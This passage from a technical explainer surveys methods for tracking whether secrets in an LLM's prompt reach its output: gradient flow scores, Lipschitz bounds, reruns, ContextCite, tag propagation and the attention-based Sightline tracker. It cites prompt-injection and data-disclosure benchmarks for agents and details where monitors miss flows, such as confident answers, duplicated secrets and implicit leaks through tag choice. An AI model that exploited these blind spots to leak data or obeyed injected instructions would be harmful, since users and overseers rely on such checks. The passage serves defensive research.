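A test on 150 output tokens from the small model Qwen 3 0.6B compared the estimates with exact values. Even with the least computation, the estimated ranking of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of 0.957 with the exact ranking. The scores themselves were much less accurate, with a relative error of 63 per cent with the least computation and 36 per cent with the most. The estimates are therefore good for finding the most influential parts of a prompt, but a rule such as "block anything above two bits" would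 need more accurate numbers.

### Confident answers have almost no local flow

A larger problem has nothing to do with estimation. Suppose the secret is a single number u and the model chooses between two tokens, "yes" with a score of 2u and "no" with a score of 0. Nudging u changes the difference between the scores twice as fast, so the slope is 2. If p is the probability of "yes", then M = 2² × p(1 − p), and with τ = 1 the GIF score is

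```
½ log₂(1 + 4p(1 − p))
```

The table shows two secrets. Its last column gives the number of bits that the model's randomly sampled answer reveals about whether the prompt contained u or −u, assuming both were equally likely.

| Secret u | Probability of "yes" | GIF score | Exact flow for the same noise | Revealed about u or −u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.9 | 0.22 bits | 0.24 bits | 0.53 bits |
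| 3.45 | 0.999 | 0.003 bits | 0.016 bits | 0.99 bits |

From the first row to the second, the GIF score falls by a factor of 77, while the answer reveals almost twice as much about the secret. If the software always picked the more probable token, the answer would reveal the full bit in both cases. The secret determines the answer, but a small perturbation cannot change that answer when one token is much more probable than the other. The fourth column also shows the gap in the theorem. With noise of this size, the score in the second row is less than a fifth of the flow it approximates.

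Xu and colleagues proved that this happens in every model that ends in a softmax. If p_max is the probability of the most likely token, then

```
trace(M) ≤ 2(1 − p_max) · ‖WJ‖²
```

where ‖WJ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of WJ. The reason lies in F. Its largest eigenvalue is at most its trace, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and this is at most 1 − p_max², which is at most 2(1 − p_max). As the model approaches certainty, the trace and the GIF score both go to zero unless the scores become more sensitive to the secret at the same time. Ordinary gradients of the answer's log-probability have the same weakness, because their size is at most √2(1 − p) times the largest factor by which WJ can stretch a nudge.

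A steeper slope does not necessarily make the trace better at detecting flow. With a slope of 20 and u = 1, the trace of M is only 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, yet changing u to −1 still turns "yes" into "no". Lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution before the software picks a token, also drives the trace to zero whenever one token has the highest score, although the most probable answer stays the same.

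Confident answers are common. In one in five of the answers Xu and colleagues collected from Qwen3-8B, the most likely token had, on average, more than 99 per cent of the probability. Short decisions such as "approved" are typical examples. Copied access keys may be another, since a model that has written half a key often gives the rest a probability close to 1.

To test the effect on real prompts, the researchers took text that programs had inserted into prompts and sorted it by how confident the model was in its answer. Three language models had labelled whether each answer visibly reflected the inserted text, which Xu and colleagues call reach. The table covers the most confident fifth. It gives each method's AUROC, which is the chance, in per cent, that the method scores a text that reached the answer higher than one that did not, so guessing gives 50.

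| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, trained on attention weights | 96.0 | 94.0 | 92.7 | 90.9 |
| GIF, summed over the answer's first 32 tokens | 62.5 | 75.3 | 69.2 | 66.7 |
| GIF, next token only | 49.2 | 65.0 | 56.8 | 59.4 |

Sightline had an advantage because it learned from labels of the same kind, and its own developers ran the comparison. But a method that learned from no labels scored between 84 and 89 by removing the text and measuring the drop in the answer's probability. Lack of training therefore explains only a small part of GIF's result. GIF was built to measure local flow, and the experiment indicates that for confident answers, local flow is a poor guide to whether the secret reached the output.

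### GIF in tests with agents

Štorek and colleagues evaluated GIF on agents that read documents and call tools. Two of their three benchmarks, AgentDojo and MSB, concern integrity. An attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads, and the agent may carry them out. The third, AgentDAM, concerns confidentiality. An agent with private information in its prompt works on websites such as GitLab, Reddit and an online shop, and AgentDAM checks whether it discloses protected details in what it posts or types.

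Six open models, from Qwen 3 8B to GPT OSS 120B, produced the runs. For each action, GIF ranked the tokens the agent had read by their influence on that action. The researchers calculated what share of the top-ranked tokens belonged to the attacker's instructions or to the private information, and used the highest share in a run as that run's score. An AUROC of 1 means that every run with a violation scored above every run without one. The ranges below cover cutoffs from the top 5 to the top 50 tokens, with results averaged over the six models.

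| Benchmark | What goes wrong | GIF | Gradient of the chosen token's score | RTBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | the agent obeys injected instructions | 0.75–0.91 | 0.73–0.90 | 0.56–0.84 |
| MSB | the agent obeys injected instructions | 0.84–0.92 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.53–0.76 |
| AgentDAM | the agent discloses private data | 0.64–0.75 | 0.61–0.74 | 0.54–0.57 |

GIF scored higher on all three averages than the researchers' version of RTBAS, the attention-based tracker for tool calls, though RTBAS scored higher on AgentDojo for one of the six models at most cutoffs. The simpler gradient method in the fourth column came very close to GIF. It measures only the effect on one token's raw score, not on the rest of the distribution, so most of the benefit on these tasks seems to come from using derivatives. Ranking the tokens also hides much of the saturation problem. All the tokens in a ranking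 share the same output and therefore the same F, so a confident answer lowers their scores together and may leave their order intact.

GIF was clearly weakest on confidentiality. The paper's abstract reports "near-perfect recall" for GIF on its own, without a second model to check its alarms, but the detailed results for that setting give no recall figures. The yes-or-no tag also has perfect recall, so high recall means little without the false-alarm rate. If the scores of clean and leaking runs followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would have to flag about 75 per cent of the clean runs to catch 95 per cent of the leaks. With an AUROC of 0.92, the best MSB figure, it would have to flag about 37 per cent.

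The difference probably arises because influence means different things in the two kinds of test. When an attacker's text strongly influences an agent's action, something has usually gone wrong. But private information can influence an action legitimately, as when an agent uses a customer's history to choose a product without mentioning that history. The score doesn't distinguish such use from disclosure.

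GIF was more useful for choosing what a second model should look at. The researchers marked the one to three most influential passages and asked a language model whether to allow the action. The model's detection scores were 0.97 to 1.22 times those it achieved when reading the whole run. With only the top passage marked, it used 63 to 73 per cent fewer tokens on the two integrity benchmarks, but only about a fifth fewer on AgentDAM, because those agents keep little history and most of the text is in a few large web pages.

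Outsiders cannot compute these derivatives for closed models, so Štorek and colleagues used Qwen 3 0.6B to analyse the AgentDojo runs of Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 120B. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, changed by at most 0.7 points, even though one of the analysed models was 200 times larger. Using the small model takes much less compute, and the result suggests that the method could work on closed models. It also means that the ranking depends largely on how the texts relate to each other, and much less on which model wrote the answer. The soundness theorem covers only the small model's calculation, and the researchers did not report this test for AgentDAM, where it would matter most for secrets.

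In one of their examples, an agent rewrites a user's private notes as a public Reddit comment that includes a neighbour's name but not the home address in the same notes. GIF gives the address a flow of zero, as a secrecy monitor should, whereas attention in the last layer still assigns it 9 per cent. The yes-or-no rule would have tagged the comment with both the name and the address. Štorek and colleagues describe GIF's result as certifying zero flow, but the theorem supports only the narrower claim that small changes to the address had no measurable effect on the comment. A local score could still be close to zero even if the model would have written something different for an address in another town.

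### Bounds that would cover a different secret

A bound that held for every secret would close this gap. The usual candidate is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

```
‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖    for all inputs x and y
```

If f gives the token scores, replacing one PIN with another can change the scores by at most L times the distance between the two PINs' embeddings, however confident the answer is. The simplest way to find such an L for an ordinary neural network is to multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this product as easy to compute but typically loose. Forty layers that can each double a change already give a bound of about 10¹², even if no change to the input is ever doubled more than a few times.

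Attention makes matters worse because its scores multiply queries by keys, so its steepness has no upper limit if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that a bound exists only for inputs of limited size and grows with the square root of the text's length. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a tighter bound that depends on how a head spreads its attention, but this bound is also local and was tested on an image model. *BlockCert* (2025), which certifies simplified copies of a transformer's blocks, assumes the Lipschitz property it needs because nobody can currently prove it for real models.

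Another approach is to train the model so that a small bound holds. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did this for language models with 145 million parameters. A model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21 per cent of the time, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The true sensitivity is far smaller, since the largest number inside that model was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, but a bound that large rules out nothing. Even a bound of 10 would be weak protection, because a change of 10 in the difference between two tokens' scores multiplies the odds between them by about 22,000. *LipNeXt* (2026) reaches a billion parameters with useful certificates, but for image recognition, and it attributes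 the difficulty with attention to the lack of a straightforward way to control its Lipschitz bound.

Certified verification calculates bounds for a particular prompt instead. The software starts with a small region around the prompt's embeddings and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible result. Softmax is one of the main obstacles because the range for each attention weight depends on the ranges of all the scores. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest bound derivable from separate ranges for the scores, but in the paper's artificial tests the share of cases it could certify fell from 18 per cent with 4 tokens to 0.7 per cent with 16 and zero with 32 or more. The strongest attacks tried still failed on average at those lengths, so much of the shortfall came from loose bounds. Tighter bounds would have to account for how the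 scores vary together.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks some of these connections in models up to the size of GPT-2. Its method can certify, for every input in the region, which token an attention head attends to most, or that the head's total attention to a span stays above some minimum. On the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method certified 41.1 per cent of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9 per cent. Each case took about 2,700 seconds. Beyond the first layer, the bounds depend partly on sampling with a safety margin.

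The regions are still too small for tracking secrets. Zhang and colleagues mainly tested radii of 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest embedding of a different token. The radius would have to be 14 to 33 times as large to cover replacing even one token with its closest neighbour, and a different PIN or diagnosis will usually be further away.

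## Rerunning the model without the secret

The tester deletes or replaces the secret, runs the model again and compares the results. This can show what the model would have written for a very different PIN, which attention weights and derivatives can't, because they describe what happens close to the recorded prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes reruns like this as one way to decide which tags an agent's action should carry.

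The test compares two runs, as the definition of noninterference requires. A monitor that watches only one run can't do this. A tracker can repeat a call to a language model as often as its budget allows, because the call has no effect on the world until somebody acts on the text.

### What a finite number of reruns can show

If two outputs differ by more than chance would explain, the secret affected them, and one such pair disproves noninterference. Matching outputs prove much less. Take the earlier prompt that makes the model say hello only if the PIN is even. If the tester replaces 4821 with 7395, both runs produce silence, although the silence reveals that the PIN is odd. If a share f of the alternative secrets would change the output, n alternatives drawn at random all miss the flow with probability

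```
(1 − f)ⁿ
```

Here f is about one half, so ten reruns miss the flow about once in a thousand attempts. When a login assistant rejects a wrong guess, only one of the 9,999 other PINs would have changed the answer, and ten reruns will almost certainly find nothing. After 300 reruns without a change, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that f is below 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. Trying all 10,000 PINs would show whether f is zero for one particular prompt. A random key of 20 letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values, which is too many to try.

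Xu and colleagues found such misses in realistic prompts. They took 906 texts from calls in which Qwen3-8B was very confident of its answer, replaced each text with several different values, and regenerated the answers. In 84 cases where the text had reached the answer, the first replacement left the answer unchanged but another changed it.

Deletion differs slightly from noninterference because it compares a secret with no secret. A model might reply "I can't share the PIN" for every PIN, and "I don't have a PIN" once the tester has deleted it. This change reveals only that a PIN exists.

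### Comparing texts, probabilities and distributions

The simplest test is to compare the two texts directly. If the software picks words at random, two runs of the same prompt can also differ, so the tester first has to measure how often they do. Always picking the most probable word reduces the problem but does not remove it. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the last digits, and on a busy server that order can depend on which other requests share the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can swap the ranking of two words with nearly equal scores. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a fixed random seed removes the sampling noise, but removing the numerical noise requires software whose results do not depend on the batch. Deleting a secret also shortens the prompt, which may change the order of additions,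 so replacing it with text of equal length makes a cleaner comparison.

A second approach keeps the recorded answer and asks how probable it would have been without the secret. Leave-one-out does this for each span in turn. In the notation of *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), Y is the recorded answer, C the set of spans, cᵢ the span under test and X the rest of the prompt:

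```
score(i) = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ, X)
```

If the answer "approved" has a probability of 0.9 with a customer's record and 0.3 without it, the record scores log 3, or about 1.1. The software runs the recorded words through the model instead of sampling new ones, so the only noise left is from rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found this noise negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

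Unlike a derivative, this score can be large for a confident answer, since removing a secret that decided the answer makes the answer unlikely. It is small whenever the answer stays likely without the secret. The score also takes the earlier words of the answer as given, so scoring one sentence at a time can miss a secret's influence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the document that contains the birth year barely affects the probability of the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first. A tracker should therefore score the whole answer, including the token that ends it.

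The third comparison covers everything the model might have written. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for programs that call language models, has to state noninterference in terms of probabilities because the models' outputs are random. A tester who can see only text has to make the comparison with a statistical test. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) draws several answers from each prompt, measures how similar they are, and reshuffles the similarity scores to see how often chance alone would produce an equally large difference. The method gives the size of the shift and a p-value. Its later version, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), notes that the method works with any model the tester can sample from. But it measures similarity of meaning, so it could overlook a secret that changes one digit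 of the answer.

Small effects take many samples to detect. For the two PINs that gave "Hello" probabilities of 0.990 and 0.991, a tester who sees only text would need about 150,000 answers from each prompt to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

All three comparisons depend on what the tester puts in the secret's place. Deleting the secret can change the meaning of the surrounding text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate this with "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. Replacing the secret with a realistic alternative keeps the passage intact, but may happen to lead to the same answer. For secrecy, the natural alternatives are the values that the observer considers possible.

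Xu and colleagues had a language model write one replacement for each text and measured how much the swap changed the recorded answer's probability. They scored each method by averaging two F1 scores, one for texts that reached the answer and one for texts that did not. Replacement scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on four models, compared with 75 to 79 for leave-one-out and about 47 for tagging everything.

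### Removing many spans at random

For m spans, leave-one-out needs m + 1 runs, as *Jevidence* (2026) notes, so a prompt of 98 sentences takes 99. ContextCite, an earlier method by two of the researchers behind AT2, handled such a prompt with 32. In each run it removes every sentence with probability one half and records the probability f of the original answer. It then fits a linear formula:

```
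log( f / (1 − f) )  ≈  b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d
```

Here d is the number of sentences, and vⱼ is 1 if sentence j stayed in the prompt and 0 if it was removed. The logarithm on the left can take any value, so it suits a linear formula better than a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. The weight wⱼ becomes sentence j's score.

Ordinarily, 32 measurements cannot determine 98 weights. ContextCite uses LASSO, a fitting method that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets most weights to zero. This works when only a few sentences matter. If k of the d sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log d, so doubling the prompt's length adds few runs. In tests with planted instructions, ContextCite ranked the planted sentence first more than 95 per cent of the time.

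Using a smaller model for the reruns can reduce the compute further. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out this way, but the smaller the model, the less its scores matched those of the original.

### A password that appears twice

Suppose a password appears in documents A and B, and the model prints it.

| Documents in the prompt | Probability of the recorded answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 |
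| B only | 0.98 |
| A only | 0.98 |
| neither | almost 0 |

Removing A alone doesn't change the answer, and neither does removing B alone, so leave-one-out clears both documents. The answer then carries neither tag, even though it is a password the model found in those documents. Each test correctly showed that one document was unnecessary, but only while the other was present, so the two results together don't justify dropping both tags. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that when a text has several interchangeable copies, a removal changes the output only if it takes out every copy.

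Some methods give duplicated text a score of zero by design. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each part of a prompt by the information it adds to all the other parts, and prove that two exact duplicates both get zero. That may be reasonable for measuring whether repetition added anything, but a tracker that dropped tags from any text scoring zero would drop them from both documents.

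ContextCite copes better because some of its random removals take out both copies. Suppose the left side of its formula is H while any copy remains and 0 when none does. A sentence with no duplicate then gets a weight of H. If there are k copies, removing one matters only when the same run has also removed the other k − 1, so with many runs and no penalty the weight of each is

```
H / 2ᵏ⁻¹
```

If the prompt contains three copies of the password, each copy gets a quarter of the original weight. With six copies, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the 32 runs removes them all, and then ContextCite has no evidence that the password mattered.

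Xu and colleagues measured the effect by adding extra copies of a text and an unrelated passage to prompts. They kept the cases in which the text appeared in the answer every time, and checked how often each method scored the original text above the unrelated passage. Without extra copies, leave-one-out had an AUROC of 92.9 to 96.6, where 50 is chance. The table gives the results with two extra copies.

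| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 67.1 | 54.0 | 68.8 | 62.0 |
| ContextCite | 90.4 | 64.9 | 88.1 | 81.5 |
| Replacement | 91.8 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 90.4 |

Replacement probably still works because the new value contradicts the remaining copies, which slightly lowers the model's confidence in the old value. Sightline, which reads attention weights and removes nothing, scored at least 99 on every model.

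Real documents repeat facts often enough for this to matter. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked questions about long documents and found that 19.5 per cent relied on a fact that also appeared outside the place marked as its source. For financial reports, it was 14 questions out of 26. They then tested four models on prompts that contained such copies. For 41 to 56 per cent of the correct answers, depending on the model, hiding the marked place left the answer correct, but hiding every known copy made it wrong. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model. ContextCite gave the marked passage about a third of the score it gave passages without copies, roughly as the formula predicts.

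What a model learned in training can act as another copy of the secret. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), leave-one-out scored only 54 to 67 at detecting whether a statement came from the supplied documents, and ContextCite performed at chance on the one model tested. The paper attributes this to the model being able to produce the same statement from its other sources or from its training.

### Removing groups of spans

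The obvious remedy is to remove several spans at once, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of spans. With 20 spans there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 possible subsets. With 100 spans there are 161,700 triples.

A tracker can avoid most of this work if it finds the copies first. An exact search will find a repeated password but not a paraphrase. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact, search for its key words and numbers, and check each match. This found about 55 per cent of the pages with copies. Hiding the passages it found still achieved 78 per cent of the extra effect of hiding all known copies, in each of three models. Hiding every passage with a matching word or number removed the answer more often, but hid three times as much of the page.

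Another shortcut is to remove everything with the same tag at once. If documents A and B are both tagged "secret", a single rerun without them shows whether the answer depended on them. This is the basis of permissive tag propagation, which *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) introduced to reduce label creep.

The search starts with the join of all the documents' tags and tries less restrictive ones. For each candidate, it keeps only the documents that the candidate tag allows and measures how well the model still predicts the original answer, using perplexity (one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens). If perplexity rises by no more than a tolerance λ, the search accepts the candidate and looks for an even less restrictive one.

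Suppose λ is 0.2 and the mean probability is 0.8 with all the documents, which gives a perplexity of 1.25. If the mean falls to 0.7 without the secret documents, perplexity rises by 0.18 to 1.43, and the answer loses its secret tag. If it falls to 0.5, perplexity rises by 0.75 to 2, and the tag stays. Like RTBAS, the system then runs the model again with only the permitted material and returns the new answer. A wrong judgement about influence can therefore make the answer worse, but it cannot put text from an excluded document into it.

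With two tags, the search needs only one comparison. If each of 14 documents has its own tag, there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations. The search skips everything below a combination that fails, because it assumes that removing more documents never helps. Siddiqui and colleagues proved that the search finds all the least restrictive tags if this assumption is true. It is not always true, because irrelevant documents can distract a model.

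They tested two versions. One puts the retrieved documents in the prompt and reruns the model for each combination. The other uses a nearest-neighbour language model, which keeps the documents out of the prompt and mixes two predictions:

```
p(next token) = γ · p(from similar passages in the documents) + (1 − γ) · p(from the model)
```

Only the first term depends on the documents, so the software can drop a document by recalculating that term from stored data. This takes one extra model call per question, no matter how many combinations the search tries.

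The first test used invented identity numbers and birth dates, scattered and repeated across documents so that several combinations could answer each question. With Llama 2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, the prompt version found exactly the right set of tags for 86 per cent of the questions, up from 81 per cent before an extra filtering step. The nearest-neighbour version did so for 53 and 58 per cent. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for 2 and 13 per cent.

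The other two tests used tags for trusted and untrusted sources. Of 3,465 questions about news articles, 647 did not need the untrusted article. The prompt version with the smaller model dropped the untrusted tag for 57 per cent of these, but 23 per cent of the tags it dropped were on answers that had needed the article. The last test used 40 handwritten agent conversations, and the prompt version should have dropped the tag in 20 of them. It did so in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one, and wrongly dropped the tag in one or two of the other 20.

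These results are somewhat favourable to the method because, for the first two datasets, the search used the correct answer from the dataset instead of the model's own. The results also depended heavily on λ, and the best value for the news articles was much higher than for the identity numbers, so a company would have to tune it for each use. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a tracker that could support this kind of propagation, but omits the propagation for simplicity.

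### What the reruns cost

Scoring a recorded answer is fairly fast because the model processes all its words at once. Xu and colleagues tested leave-one-out, ContextCite and replacement on prompts with few inserted texts, and each method took well under a second per call. Writing the replacement values took about 16 seconds and cost about 1.5 cents per text. Generating a new answer for each rerun is also slower than scoring a recorded one, because the model has to write it word by word.

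Reusing the cache saves time if the secret comes late in the prompt, because the software can reuse only the entries for text before the secret. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest sorting the documents by tag and putting them last, so that each rerun only removes documents from the end. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes how cached and freshly computed runs can give different answers to the same request, so both runs in a comparison should use the cache in the same way.

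### When the choice of tag gives the secret away

Permissive propagation can still leak information through the same channel as RTBAS, because it reads the secret documents when deciding what to exclude. Suppose a hospital visitor asks which menu a patient will get. The patient's record is secret, but a public notice says that patients get the standard menu unless their record lists a different one.

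| Patient's record | First answer, using everything | Is it likely without the record? | What the visitor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| no condition | standard menu | yes | "standard menu", without a secret tag |
| diabetes | low-sugar menu | no | nothing, because the answer keeps its secret tag |

The visitor never receives text the model wrote using the record, but can tell from the missing answer that the patient has some condition. This is an implicit flow, as when the PIN determined whether the model output "hello". Siddiqui and colleagues' safety guarantee covers the text of the answer once the system has chosen a tag, but not the choice of tag, which depends on the record.

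With two possible tags, the choice of tag reveals at most one bit per answer, but these bits can add up over many questions. If the visitor can see which of 14 separately tagged documents the system kept, each answer could reveal up to 14 bits.

The system can prevent this by fixing the tag before it reads any secret. Siddiqui and colleagues mention this option as a way to skip the search. If the recipient is already known, the program can retrieve only the documents that person may see. The researchers consider their method most useful when the recipient is not known in advance, for example when a system stores an answer for reuse or when somebody may forward an email. The tracker then has to treat the tag as secret too, and hide from unauthorised readers whether an answer received one.

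## Deciding which tags to drop and counting the misses

Attention weights, derivatives and reruns each give a score for how strongly a secret may have affected an answer, but no score is low enough to prove that the secret had no effect. A tracker that must never miss a flow therefore has to keep every tag, so nearly everything the model writes is restricted. To be useful, a tracker needs a second step that drops tags from answers the secret did not affect. This step will sometimes drop the wrong tag, so its designer has to decide what it should predict and how often it may be wrong.

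### Reach, local flow and leaks

Sightline's second step predicts reach. A text in the prompt reaches an answer if the answer visibly reflects it, by copying it, transforming it or basing a decision on it. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) developed the labelling scheme behind this idea in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*. They collected 9,083 pairs, each containing a text that a Python program inserts into a prompt and the model's output, and used 24 labels to describe how the output relates to the text. The labels depend on the output's form (prose, structured data or code) and on how much of the text survives in it.

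| What survives | Some of the labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The exact words | Fragment Copy, Keyword Echo | "GDP of France" appears again in the answer |
| The meaning | Paraphrase Rewrite, Translation | "login bug" becomes "authentication issue" |
| The main points | General Summarization | a 500-word document becomes two sentences |
| One property | Binary Decision, Computed Number | a product review becomes the score 4 |
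| Nothing visible | Ignored, Missing Context, Missing Capabilities, Policy Refusal | a standing instruction leaves no trace |

The four labels in the last row mean that the text did not reach the output. Missing Context applies when the model lacked the information to use the text, Missing Capabilities when it lacked the tools, and Policy Refusal when it declined to use the text. About 15 per cent of the pairs fell into this group. GPT-5.2 assigned the labels, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two researchers agreed with each other at 0.79, and GPT-5.2 agreed with their joint verdict at 0.82.

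Reach can be present when local flow is close to zero, as when a customer's record leads a model to answer "approved" with near certainty. Local flow can also be present without reach, as when a different PIN would slightly change the probability of "Hello". Reach differs from a leak because it doesn't depend on who reads the answer. A diagnosis in a letter to the patient's own doctor has reached the letter without being leaked.

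A secret can also leak in cases that the labels count as no reach. Policy Refusal is one such label, although a refusal can give a secret away, as with the hospital assistant that would not discuss one patient's diet. The label Ignored can be wrong too. In a follow-up test, the researchers checked whether attackers could use inserted texts to influence dangerous operations such as running code. Of 41 cases in which the text had only non-reaching labels, two were real flows that the labelling had missed. The researchers give the example of a system prompt that subtly affected the style of the generated code. A tracker trained on such labels will tend to miss the same kinds of cases.

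### From attention weights to a score

To decide whether a text reached an answer, Sightline runs the model once over the recorded prompt and answer. For each inserted text and each attention head, it collects the reading mass at every position that predicts a word of the answer, then summarizes these values with three statistics. Suppose the answer has three words and one head has the following reading masses for a text.

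| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mass on the secret | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Reading mass on the whole prompt, without its first token | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first statistic is the mean reading mass, 0.11. The second is the peak, 0.30, which picks up a single strong read that a long answer would dilute in the mean. The third is the secret's share of what the head reads from the prompt, 0.11 / 0.50 = 0.22. This share leaves out the first token, which is often an attention sink. Sightline then takes logarithms, so that a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.01 to 0.1. Each inserted text gets 3,456 numbers, three for each of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads.

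A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, combines these numbers into one score:

```
score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₄₅₆x₃₄₅₆
```

Xu and colleagues fitted the constant b and the weights w to several thousand labelled examples. In one of the paper's examples, a program inserts a user's query and a delimiter (a marker that separates parts of the prompt). The model attends to both but uses only the query. Sightline gives the query a score of 5.7 and the delimiter −6.7.

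Some of the weights have to be negative. In the earlier example of two heads that cancel each other out, no score that rises with attention in every head could rank the secret above the public note. Subtracting head B's attention from head A's ranks them correctly, giving the secret 0.4 and the note −0.4. Negative weights seem necessary for real heads too. When the researchers forced the score to rise with every reading mass, its AUROC on their development data fell from 96.5 to about 92.

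The routing bound limits how much can flow through faint reads, but the negative weights also let the score fall as attention rises, so the score no longer follows that bound. Any guarantee about missed flows therefore has to come from statistics.

### A threshold with a known miss rate

Sightline sets its threshold with conformal prediction, a method that turns any score into a decision with a chosen average error rate. It needs n examples in which a text is known to have reached the answer. If α is the acceptable miss rate, the rule is

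```
k = α(n + 1), rounded down
τ = the k-th lowest of the n scores
keep the tag if the new score is at least τ
```

With 999 examples and α = 1%, k is 10, and the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new text that has also reached its answer comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The tracker misses the text only if its score is among the lowest ten, so the chance of a miss is at most 10 in 1,000.

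The argument holds even if the score is inaccurate or the model is poorly understood. A poor score doesn't cause more misses on average, but the tracker drops fewer unnecessary tags, because some texts that reached the answer will score very low and pull the threshold down. With fewer than 99 examples, k is zero at a 1 per cent miss rate, so the tracker keeps every tag.

Its main assumption is exchangeability, meaning the examples and the new case could swap places without changing the probabilities. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes this informally as a distribution that stays the same across time and places of use. Calls in one program often share a prompt template, and a tracker that misses one of their flows tends to miss the others. Xu and colleagues therefore group each repository with its forks (copies that other programmers have developed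 further) and draw one flow at random from each group.

The 1 per cent is also an average over possible sets of examples, and a company has only one set. With 999 examples and the tenth-lowest score as the threshold, the true miss rate has about a 46 per cent chance of exceeding 1 per cent. Using the sixth-lowest score instead lowers this chance to below 10 per cent, but the tracker then keeps more unnecessary tags.

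### Tests on programs the tracker had not seen

Xu and colleagues trained Sightline on one collection of open-source programs and tested it on another, with 4,918 inserted texts from 2,103 repository families. Four open models, each with up to 8 billion parameters, answered the prompts. Three other models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1, judged whether each text had reached the answer, first separately and then after seeing one another's reasons. Their majority verdict was used as the reference label.

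The prompt templates were real, but the researchers could not run thousands of strangers' programs to get the data that filled them. Instead, a language model read the code and proposed a plausible value for each inserted text. Three of the researchers judged 95 of 100 sampled values plausible, and reach stayed the same for 96 to 98 per cent of a sample when other models proposed the values. A company's real confidential files may still be longer, messier or more repetitive than the proposed values.

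The table shows the range across the four models for Sightline and the seven methods compared with it. Accuracy is the same average of two F1 scores used for replacement and leave-one-out. The other columns show the percentage of unnecessary tags each method cleared when calibrated for a 1 per cent miss rate, either on families from the test collection or on the older collection.

| Method | Accuracy | Unnecessary tags cleared, same collection | Unnecessary tags cleared, older collection |
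|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 81–87 | 44–66 | 44–60 |
| Replacement | 79–81 | 15–22 | 0–16 |
| ContextCite | 77–79 | 15–19 | 1–7 |
| Leave-one-out | 75–79 | 13–19 | 0–17 |
| RTBAS | 73–74 | 15–29 | 12–36 |
| AT2 | 71–76 | 1–38 | 7–38 |
| AttnTrace | 65–70 | 22–27 | 16–22 |
| GIF, 32 tokens | 60–68 | 1–12 | 3–22 |

When calibrated on the same collection, Sightline cleared 43.9 to 65.6 per cent of the unnecessary tags, at least 1.6 times as many as the best other method on each model. Replacement came second in accuracy on three of the four models but cleared few tags. This is because the threshold at a 1 per cent miss rate depends on the few texts with the lowest scores. This affects GIF most, since its scores approach zero for confident answers.

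Training on labels explains only part of Sightline's lead. The other methods still scored 3 to 24 points lower when given the same labels and basic facts about each call, such as its length. A classifier that used the model's hidden states instead of its attention scored 70 to 72. Asking Qwen3-8B directly whether a text had reached the answer was nearly useless, because its answer was yes about 99 per cent of the time.

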